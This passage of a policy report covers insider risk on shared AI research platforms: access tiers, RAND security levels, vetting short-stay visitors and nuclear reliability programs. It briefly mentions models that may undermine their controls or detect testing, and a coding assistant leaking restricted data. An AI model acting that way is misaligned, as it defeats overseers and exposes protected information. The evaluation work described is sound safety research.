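Tiers also tend to widen with use. If one in ten of the 850 gets access to unreleased models just in case, the group that can reach them grows from 150 to 235. Giving each grant an end date tied to a particular task would slow this growth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone who has no right to see it. Giving everyone the same assistant may therefore undo much of the separation between tiers.

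In a tiered system, a two-week wait for wider access uses up about 15 per cent of a three-month stay, and visitors often cannot know in their first week what access their research will need in the eighth. An operator that wants narrow access by default therefore has to grant wider access quickly when it is needed.

### RAND's security levels and what they assume about insiders

Tiers divide users by what they need. Operators also have to decide how strong an attacker each asset must withstand, and many people in AI security use a scale from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, each named for the attackers that such a system can probably stop:

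1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making a moderate effort, or attacking many targets at once
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies
4. most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups and intelligence agencies
5. most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states

The scale first includes insiders at level 3, so an organisation at level 2 has no basis for claiming that it could stop a determined one. Level 3 covers an employee with a grievance, but not someone whom a foreign intelligence agency has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the job. That person has the agency's resources behind them, so the scale's definitions put them at level 4 or 5.

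Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from model weights to training methods. At level 2 they list need-to-know sharing, security training and set procedures for when people leave. Level 3 adds screening of new staff, software that looks for unusual behaviour, spot checks, and bans on personal devices and removable storage. By level 4 the list includes approval by two people for the most sensitive material, limits on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships.

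Some of the strict measures at level 4 work poorly for temporary users, so an operator cannot assume that copying the full list will protect a platform full of visitors. Organisations at this level make staff take holidays and rotate duties, because irregularities can surface when the usual person is away. A visitor staying 60 working days may leave before the first rotation. Travel limits are hard to apply to an academic whose home is in another country.

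The scale is based on expert judgement. For the study of training methods, RAND consulted 20 specialists, who rated how feasible each kind of attack would be. Nobody has shown that organisations at level 3 suffer fewer insider thefts than those at level 2. The scale first addresses insiders halfway up, but the specialists considered human sources the most important threat to training methods, and rated former employees and exposed passwords as usable even by the weakest attackers. Those findings matter on the example platform, where 4,000 people would leave every year if each stayed three months.

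Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect researchers to notice the constraints at level 3, and expect levels 4 and 5 to change how an organisation works. They see no need to protect everything equally, and suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. In a newsletter about the 2024 study, RAND listed reducing the number of people with access to weights, as tiers do, among the actions that organisations could take right away.

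There is little public information about which security levels companies have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from 2026, sets out requirements for level 5.

### What companies and the EU have committed to

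The safety policies of the three best-known American developers treat insiders differently. All three companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a security standard that covered many outside attackers and ordinary employees but excluded insiders who already had access to the systems that handle model weights. On the example platform, that exclusion would apply to the five people with the weights file and perhaps many of the 25 who work on models directly. These people could do the most harm. The exclusion may be realistic, since someone who works with the weights every day is very hard to stop, but it means that security depends heavily on choosing those people well.

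Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 used RAND's scale. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help to someone building weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. A company could therefore meet the recommendation for a model useful to weapon builders without defending it against insiders in RAND's sense. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed controls such as least privilege, giving each person only the access their job requires. It did not specify which insiders it covered.

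The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to state which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. They also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased model weights, train staff about insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. A visiting fellow paid by a university is not clearly an employee or contractor of the company, so the company could comply with the code's wording and still leave some temporary users unchecked.

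### Outside evaluators with high access

In late 2026 two companies began giving outsiders some of the widest access any temporary user has had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Сизов (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

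METR's first major assessment under these conditions lasted about as long as an ordinary research placement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and contributed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, an estimate outsiders could hardly have made from public information.

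OpenAI chose four assessors in November, as it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work under narrower terms:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal tests.
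- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help to monitor training.

According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

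The two companies apply their main controls at different stages. Anthropic lets METR see a great deal and then checks what METR wants to publish. It can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, but it cannot veto a report. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, but it restricts more at the start, by agreeing with each assessor which models, records and training runs the work will cover. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to a trusted research environment, and it depends more on the character of the six people, because they will still remember anything redacted from the report.

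Evaluators can also expose a platform to their own institution's security weaknesses. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. An organisation that sees several companies' secrets is an obvious target. A platform operator can reduce this risk by having visitors work on the operator's laptops, as Anthropic does.

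### Does narrow access weaken safety research?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against giving outside evaluators the narrowest possible access, as an operator concerned only with theft would. Until recently, companies often gave evaluators only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a dangerous model could already have done harm there. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, which evaluators cannot examine by querying a model. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

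Limited access also hinders research on a model's internals. A researcher who can see only the model's answers has to guess at the process behind them, and may be unable to tell a safe model from one that has recognised that it is being tested.

Critics can already point to OpenAI's pilot. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and the limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

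Companies reply that some of what evaluators see would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic gives this as its reason for showing some material to evaluators but not publishing it. This is a strong argument for protecting training methods, since a leak is permanent, but a weaker one for denying evaluators access altogether. The evaluators' published plans involve querying checkpoints, reading training records and talking to staff, none of which requires them to take a copy of the weights. An operator can allow this work on its own machines and still let very few people copy the weights.

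When a few people have wide access, everyone else still has to trust them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request would in effect add a tier of access for a few people with a public duty, who could read the evidence without publishing it.

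Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that the arrangement amounts to scrutiny and points out that Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties can also weaken security, because a host may be slow to question a friend's behaviour, as the Winnipeg laboratory's experience with escorts suggests.

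Operators can at least show how their restrictions hinder research. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could not examine and how this affects its conclusions, and METR may disclose whether its findings depend on redacted evidence. A shared platform could do the same for ordinary researchers by recording each request for wider access, the decision, the reason for it and how long it took.

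## Vetting people who will stay only a few months

Access tiers limit the people who can do serious harm to a small group, and vetting, which means checking people before giving them access, helps the operator decide who joins it. Short stays leave little time for these checks. A check that takes 30 working days uses up about half of a three-month visit if it starts on the day the person arrives.

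### Applicants with false identities

Vetting has to start with identity, because a clean record is useless if it belongs to somebody else. AI companies already face this problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue.

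The best-documented false applicants work for North Korea, whose government uses their pay from remote computing jobs to fund its weapons programmes. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports an estimate that this pay totals $800 million a year. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors allege that the two arrested men, both Americans, helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026). The allegations have not been proved in court. If the figures are right, each company paid about $43,000 on average, which is a few months' wages for an American programmer, so many of the jobs may have been as short as a research placement.

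Government employers are vulnerable too. Alger (2026), in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating*, reported in August that an unnamed federal agency had hired one of these workers.

The fraud usually needs an accomplice in the United States who provides an address, a bank account and sometimes appears in the video interview in the worker's place. The employer posts a laptop to that address, and the accomplice plugs it in and installs software that lets the real worker control it from abroad. To the employer, the worker then appears to be an American employee connecting from within the country. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm, and agents raided more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September.

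The FBI (2025) advised employers to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the company or university, to meet applicants in person where possible, and to withhold all system access until the background check is finished. For video interviews, it suggested asking applicants to point the camera out of a window or wave a hand in front of their face, which could disrupt an AI-generated image. The hand test will probably become less useful as video generation improves.

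Meeting in person is stronger evidence, but it can also fail. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States issued with ten allied countries, warns that stand-ins now meet employers face to face. The operator therefore needs to keep a photograph from the first meeting and compare it with whoever turns up to work. This is easy with a fellow who comes in every day. For a remote user, a named person at the home institution who knows the applicant can join the first video call.

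Among temporary users, contractors are the most likely to be involved in this fraud. The FBI says contract work is a common way to commit it, and has found front businesses that claim to supply technical staff for short periods. Someone who wants a salary has little reason to apply for unpaid supercomputer time, but the same method would work for someone who wanted the data.

Some of the published warning signs would also flag honest researchers. The 2026 alert lists awkward language, very long login sessions and one account used from several internet addresses, but many visiting scientists write in a second language, leave long jobs running or travel to conferences. The alert also notes that language models can now produce convincing profiles, so an applicant with clumsy English may be more likely to be an honest foreigner than a professional impostor. Refusing every video call is a stronger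 warning sign, because few honest applicants would do it.

### The remaining checks, in order

The times below for confirming identity, employment and outside ties are rough estimates. The others are based on times that the responsible government bodies published or achieved in recent years.

| Check | What it can find | Usual time | Share of a 60-day stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Forged or borrowed documents | Under an hour | Almost none |
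| Home institution | A post that does not exist, or ends early | A few days | About 5% |
| Employment and education | Invented jobs and degrees | One to three weeks | 8–25% |
| Conflicts of interest and outside funding | Undeclared employers, companies and grants | One or two hours of searching | Almost none |
| Basic criminal record, England and Wales | Unspent convictions | Up to 14 days | About 17% |
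| UK export-control certificate | Government objection to a sensitive project | 30 working days or more | 50% or more |
| US top secret clearance | Concerns in government records and interviews | Often over six months | Longer than the stay |

An operator can avoid much of the delay by starting checks when it accepts someone. A fellow who accepts a place in March and arrives in June loses no research time to a three-week check. This is harder on fast routes such as the British Gateway, where the wait is about a month. There the operator could confirm the person's identity, grant the narrowest tier of access, and finish the other checks before granting more. That departs from the FBI's advice to withhold all access, but the released models in that tier are already available to the public.

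**Home institution.** The operator can use a short form to ask the home institution whether the person works or studies there, when their contract ends, and whether it has agreed to the visit. The end date lets the operator set the account to close automatically. An authorised official's signature would also fix the weakness in the University of Bristol's terms, which rely on the visitor to commit the institution. The operator should find the official's contact details itself, since an impostor can supply a friend's telephone number. A letter from a front business isn't evidence, so the operator should also check that an unfamiliar company is genuine.

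**Employment and education.** Confirming a degree and one previous job might take two hours of staff time per person. On a platform with 2,000 arrivals a year, that would fill more than two full-time posts. Doctoral students have short histories, so a supervisor's reference may be most of what there is to check. Platforms could avoid much of this work by accepting checks that another trusted body has already made, as American nuclear plants do when they share clearance records.

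**Conflicts of interest and outside funding.** Applicants declare their other posts, grants, companies and promises to future employers, and the operator checks the answers against patents, company registers and the affiliations on their papers. These searches take little effort and can expose undeclared ties, as a published patent helped to do in the case of Xiangguo Qiu, who worked in Winnipeg. A false declaration also gives the operator grounds to end access without having to prove theft. But academics often forget honorary titles, so the operator should ask about an omission before acting on it.

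**Criminal and financial records.** The Disclosure and Barring Service, which issues criminal record certificates in England and Wales, charged £21.50 for a basic one in 2025. Checking 2,000 arrivals would cost £43,000. A certificate contains little about someone who moved to Britain last month, and a person planning to copy a dataset may have no criminal record. Financial records are even less informative here, because debt is common among students. American law requires an employer that buys a background report to get the applicant's written permission, and to show them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Platforms could do the same for users they do not employ, since background reports sometimes contain another person's records.

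**Export-control status.** Some technology needs an export licence, and American rules treat showing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Published research is mostly exempt. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires people of many nationalities to get a certificate before they study or research sensitive subjects there. The certificate is free, but official guidance has told applicants to allow at least 30 working days. The law requires these checks to consider nationality, whether or not the operator thinks it indicates risk.

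**Government vetting.** Only a government can check an applicant against intelligence records. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum set a 120-day deadline, which fell in early October. Participation is voluntary for companies, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

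The memorandum does not specify which records officials would search, or whether the help covers fellows and visitors as well as employees. It refers to private companies, so a university that runs a supercomputer may get no help. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a researcher who lost a place because of a mistaken intelligence record could not rely on it to appeal.

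A company may have reasons to keep its staff list from the government. Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). If that fear is justified, sending officials the names of foreign researchers for vetting could expose those researchers to such actions. The operator should at least tell applicants before it sends their names, so they can withdraw.

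### Why tests for bad intent mostly flag honest people

Identity, employment and funding are matters of fact, which an operator can usually settle with a document or a telephone call. Intent is much harder. Suppose a test detects a proportion *s* of malicious people and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of honest ones. If *b* is the base rate of malicious people, the chance that a flagged person is one of them is:

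*s·b* / (*s·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all applicants who are malicious and flagged. The denominator is the share who are flagged, whether malicious or honest. When *b* is tiny, there are so many honest applicants that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the best-known example. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily changes while a person answers questions, and the US government had used it to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories. The council, which belongs to the US National Academies, imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test sensitive enough to catch eight. On fairly generous assumptions about accuracy, 1,606 people would fail:

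| | Spies | Honest employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |

Here *s* is 0.8, *b* is 0.001 and *f* is about 0.16. The formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), so roughly 0.5 per cent of the people who fail are spies. Two other spies pass, and can cite that result if anyone doubts them.

A less sensitive test raises fewer false alarms but misses most of the spies. In the council's second version, only 41 people fail. Two of them are spies, and the other eight spies pass. A person who fails still has about a 95 per cent chance of being honest.

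Someone who fails the test is as likely to be malicious as honest only if *f* is as low as about *s* times *b*. With the figures above, that allows one false alarm for every 1,250 honest people. No interview, questionnaire or personality test is known to be that accurate at detecting plans to steal or sabotage. Even for the polygraph, which had been in use for decades, the National Research Council called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

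A second test helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If the 1,606 people took another test with the same error rates but independent errors, about 256 honest people and six spies would fail both. But an anxious person who fails one polygraph because of nerves is likely to fail the next for the same reason. Checking travel, funding or network records would add evidence that is more independent, but it would also intrude more on privacy.

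The proportion of applicants to a research platform who are malicious is unknown, and it can't be worked out from the public cases. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and an interview catches half of malicious applicants while wrongly flagging one honest person in 50. Of 2,000 arrivals a year, the interviewer would flag about 41, one of whom would be malicious. If the proportion is one in 10,000, the interviewer would flag about 40 a year and catch a malicious applicant roughly once in ten years. The flagged people would look much the same to the interviewer in both cases.

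A flag can still be useful if it leads to a quick, fair follow-up check. When a university has no record of an applicant's degree, someone can ask for the certificate and often settle the question that day. But an honest applicant whom an interviewer found evasive has no document that proves good intent. Operators should therefore reject people based on facts they can confirm, and treat an impression as a reason to ask more questions.

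The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the operator is protecting. The National Research Council left that decision to policymakers, who have to weigh catching spies against accusing innocent people and losing valuable staff. According to The Vindicator's *Are Polygraphs Lying?*, the council thought the polygraph was more useful for investigating a specific incident, such as a crime, than for screening everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* says that in 2006 the department, which runs the nuclear laboratories, stopped using polygraphs to screen people when it had no specific cause.

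### Nationality as a test

Supporters of nationality rules point to the power that governments have over their own citizens. A researcher's parents, property and right to return home may depend on a state that wants something from the laboratory. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires its citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Chinese recruitment schemes have offered scientists abroad money and posts. Supporters can defend these rules without accusing any individual of disloyalty, because an honest person may give way when officials visit their family. No check made before arrival can detect pressure that has not begun. Anthropic also warned in its filing, as Constantin reported, that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

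Nationality predicts misconduct poorly, though, for the same reason the polygraph does. Suppose 400 of a platform's 2,000 yearly arrivals come from listed countries, and two of the 2,000 are malicious. Even if both are among the 400, a ban would turn away 398 honest researchers to stop them, so one in 200 of those excluded would be malicious. If the risk is spread evenly across nationalities, the figure is one in 1,000, the same as if the platform excluded people at random.

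A foreign intelligence service can also get around the rule by recruiting someone with a different passport. North Korean workers pose as citizens of other countries, and the two men arrested in October were Americans. A ban would not have stopped Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's files to start a business, or the ByteDance intern, who was allegedly angry about computing resources.

Excluding people because of where they were born is also unfair to those who have done nothing wrong, some of whom left their country because they opposed its government. It may be illegal as well. British equality law counts nationality as part of race, and American law limits hiring discrimination by citizenship or national origin, except where another law requires it.

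Platforms would lose skilled researchers too. According to Rahman, Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. These visas allow skilled foreigners to work in the United States. The company told investors that tighter immigration rules could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified staff. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but universities that train many foreign doctoral students face the same difficulty.

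The argument about state pressure is strongest for the few people who can copy model weights or learn secret methods. Even with this group, an operator can ask everyone about relevant ties, such as a foreign government salary or a scholarship that requires regular reports to an embassy. It can also give researchers a confidential way to report pressure. This has to remain available after they join, and they will use it only if they do not lose their place for reporting.

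### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The US Justice Department's China Initiative was an unintended test of a country-based approach. The department launched it in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, and later charged some academics with failing to declare Chinese posts or funding. It ended the programme in February 2022 after several of these cases had collapsed. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, found that almost 90 per cent of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of defendants had been convicted by the time it was published, although many others were abroad or awaiting trial.

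Two surveys measured how scientists felt. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. About 51 per cent of the researchers of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Academics in general may worry about surveillance, so the comparison group makes this the more informative of the two surveys.

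*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, and many who think about leaving do not leave. Even if the true figures were half as large, many scientists would have been affected for each person charged.

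*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It focused on a related campaign to investigate undeclared foreign ties, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began in 2018. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially after accounting for the impact of their papers. The pandemic may explain part of the difference, because it overlapped with the investigations and disrupted travel to China for longer than travel to most other places.

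None of these studies counted how many thefts the initiative prevented. It may have deterred some, and a supporter could argue that a single stolen technology would do more harm than a small fall in publications. The studies do show that a campaign against a few people can frighten a much larger group, including many whom nobody investigated. An operator that adds a nationality rule should expect some good applicants to stay away.

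### Recent rules for American laboratories and platforms

American institutions have since adopted stricter rules, which differ in scope. A defence law of December 2024 barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with limited exceptions, from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories starting in April 2025. In September 2025 NASA confirmed that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its buildings and networks. Both rules restrict people by citizenship, but the law on weapons laboratories also covers agents of the four countries who hold other passports.

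In April 2025 NIH stopped institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from using its controlled databases, which hold genetic and other personal data. The rule is based on the institution's location rather than the user's citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at a university in Ohio could keep access, while an American at a university in Beijing would lose it. This suits a data platform better than a citizenship test, because the operator depends on the home institution to enforce the agreement and cannot easily pursue a breach in a country whose courts will not help.

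The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced on 29 April, would make the National AI Research Resource permanent and exclude anyone employed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or authorised to act on behalf of one of them. The bill takes this list of countries from defence procurement law. Citizens of those countries could still use the platform if they were based in the United States and belonged to an eligible institution. A companion bill has been before the House since 2025, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. As of June 2026 the Senate bill had gone no further than its referral to the Commerce Committee, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

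The Senate's test is fairer than a citizenship ban and closer to the concern, because it depends on whom a person works for. It still needs a clearer definition of employment. A visiting scholar on leave from a public university in Shanghai receives a salary from a state institution, and the bill does not specify whether that counts as employment by the country. The director of the National Science Foundation would have to ensure that every user met the condition.

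An operator could check open employment through the home institution and published affiliations, but someone secretly working for a foreign service would not declare it. The clause would therefore exclude people with visible ties more reliably than the agents it is meant to stop. If the foundation asked each applicant to sign a declaration, it could at least remove a user whose hidden employer was later discovered, without proving espionage.

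## Personnel reliability programs and what they achieve

Vetting stops when a user arrives, but most of the insiders in the public cases made their plans later. Personnel reliability programs cover that later period. An employer certifies people for sensitive work, keeps assessing them while they do it, and removes them if they no longer seem dependable. The United States has four established programs: for nuclear weapons in the armed forces, for the Department of Energy's weapons sites, for civilian nuclear power plants, and for laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins. Most cover mainly long-serving staff, but the power plants also admit many contractors for a few weeks at a time.

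### Nuclear weapons in the armed forces

The armed forces make one person, usually the unit's commander, responsible for deciding who is fit to work with nuclear weapons. Under the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022), the commander reads the candidate's security investigation and personnel file, consults medical staff who have screened the health records, and interviews the candidate in person. Candidates also take drug tests. Those who will work on the systems for commanding nuclear forces face random polygraphs, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

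After certification, the commander must regularly observe each person, and everyone must report anything about themselves or a colleague that could affect reliability. If someone works out of sight, the commander must reach the same level of confidence by other means, such as extra interviews and checks of medical, police and credit records. A platform operator can't directly observe remote users either, and has no right to most of those records.

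When a concern arises, the commander can suspend the person for up to three months without starting formal removal, and can extend the suspension to a year. To remove someone, the commander must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a reviewing official then examines the decision. An earlier Department of Defense instruction (2012) stated that removal was neither a punishment nor a basis for disciplinary action. But removal goes on the person's permanent record, and only the head of their service or agency can approve a return.

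Two details of the manual would suit a research platform. A commander can certify someone provisionally during a new investigation if an earlier one is recent enough. The person's badge shows this status, and two provisionally certified people cannot form a two-person team. The manual also limits what commanders learn about people's health. A medical officer decides which health facts are relevant to the job, and can have a victim of sexual assault suspended from nuclear duties without revealing the assault.

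At the end of 2016 the armed forces had 47,067 certified people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. About 10,600 were in the main program, and the rest were Air Force security staff certified under a separate standard for carrying arms. In the 1970s and 1980s the services removed roughly 3 to 5 per cent of certified people a year, mostly for problems such as drug use and misconduct.

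Removal is often temporary. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom it had earlier removed or rejected, and found 2,628 (83 per cent) eligible again. Some may have recovered from an illness, and the department had dropped some of its old grounds for exclusion, such as the effects of hypnosis on someone's work, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate. It still suggests that an operator should not treat a past removal as proof that someone is untrustworthy.

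GAO also described how paperwork had taken priority over the program's purpose. Inspectors went through hundreds of files and could mark a unit down for using the wrong colour of ink. To protect themselves, some commanders suspended people for every medical appointment off the base, whether or not it could affect their reliability. After two reviews in 2014, the department simplified its standards and told inspectors to rely more on interviews and discussion of realistic scenarios. When GAO reported, the Air Force had not yet studied how well its revised standard for security staff was working.

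### Weapons sites and biological laboratories

Most people at the Department of Energy's weapons sites work for contractors. The department's Human Reliability Program covers them as well as government employees, according to the department's *Establishment of and Procedures for the Human Reliability Program*. The program dates from the department's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), a rule that merged two older schemes. Each year a supervisor, a medical team, a manager and a security official separately assess every certified person. The supervisor must consider security concerns as well as the quality of the person's work, according to the department's *What Is the HRP?* Certified people also take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year.

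A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must immediately take them off sensitive duties. The department treats this removal as a precaution, and it is not in itself a reason to stop the person's pay. If it were, a supervisor might hesitate to act on doubts about a colleague. If the department later withdraws certification, the person can ask for a hearing.

Biological laboratories have a lighter scheme. Anyone who wants to work with select agents, the germs and toxins on a federal control list, must first pass an FBI check against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. According to *Personnel Reliability*, guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, laboratories must also keep assessing people who work with Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, which includes anthrax and Ebola. The government introduced this requirement in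 2012. Laboratories must train staff to report problems in themselves and their colleagues, but they can largely design their own assessments.

Few applicants fail the FBI check. By 2009 the government had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, or 0.6 per cent, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. Appeals at that time could correct only factual errors, so those 22, more than one in nine of everyone rejected, had been turned down because of wrong information. There may have been other such cases, since most of those rejected never appealed.

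### Nuclear plants and their outage workers

A nuclear power plant shuts down a reactor for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, usually for about a month. It may bring in around 1,000 extra workers for the job, including welders, pipefitters and inspectors, many of whom then move on to another plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, holds a contractor who stays four weeks to the same basic standard as a permanent employee. To enter the protected part of the site without an escort, both go through these steps:

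1. The applicant discloses their history, and the plant confirms their identity, recent employment, credit record and references. The FBI checks their fingerprints against criminal records.
2. The applicant takes a written psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist reviews the result and may ask for an interview.
3. The applicant takes drug and alcohol tests.
4. The plant trains the applicant in its rules and in how to recognise and report worrying behaviour.
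5. A reviewing official decides. Anyone refused access can learn the reasons and ask for an independent review within the company.

Before the attacks of September 2001, plants could admit outage workers temporarily while some of these checks were unfinished. The regulator then ended that practice, so to admit people quickly, plants now share the results of their checks through an industry database called the Personnel Access Data System. If a welder left one plant two months ago, the next plant mainly has to check what happened since then. After more than a year away, the welder needs a fuller update, and after three years, a completely new investigation.

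The shared records also include refusals, so a worker who cheats on a drug test in Ohio cannot escape that record by applying in Georgia. The system works because every plant follows the same federal rules and can trust the others' checks. But an error in the records can also hurt a worker's chances across the whole industry, which makes the right to a review especially important.

Once workers are inside, supervisors and colleagues must report signs of drug use, exhaustion or other behaviour that could endanger the plant. Workers must report their own arrests. Most of the periodic checks in these American schemes, however, come round too rarely to reach someone on a short stay:

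| Check | Usual interval |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's formal review, weapons sites and power plants | 1 year |
| FBI check, biological laboratories | 3 years |
| Criminal and credit records, power plants | 5 years, or 3 for some critical jobs |
| Background investigation, nuclear weapons | 5 years |

Random drug tests also miss most workers who stay only briefly. Each year a plant must carry out at least half as many random tests as it has workers. At that rate, a contractor who stays 30 days has about a 4 per cent chance of selection, and one who stays three months has about a 12 per cent chance. Screening of temporary staff therefore depends mainly on the test before admission. Roughly one test in a hundred finds a violation, and most violations come to light before the worker is admitted.

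The penalties are harsher for dishonesty than for drug use. A worker normally loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive test and for five years after a second, but anyone who tampers with a test loses access permanently. Plants must also offer their own employees confidential help with personal problems. The regulator does not require them to offer it to contractors' employees, so the workers supervisors know least may also have the least support.

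Visitors who have not gone through the checks need an escort. The plant trains escorts, tells them what the visitor is there to do, and makes sure they can call for help. At the Winnipeg laboratory, by contrast, escorts were scientific hosts with their own research to finish. Escorting suits a specialist who comes for two days, but escorting a fellow for 60 working days would take up much of another person's time.

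Even a strict scheme depends on people reporting their concerns. Sharif Mobley, an American, worked for contractors at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and passed their checks. Yemen arrested him in 2010 on suspicion of links to al-Qaeda. There is no public evidence that he harmed a plant, but former co-workers recalled militant remarks that they had not reported.

Shared records would be the easiest part for research platforms to copy, but platforms would first need a common standard for vetting. Without one, a university in Bristol has no way of knowing what a laboratory in California means by "vetted". The savings would also be smaller than at nuclear plants, because outage workers return to the industry year after year, while many fellows come only once. Plants also have legal powers that platforms lack, including access to FBI criminal records.

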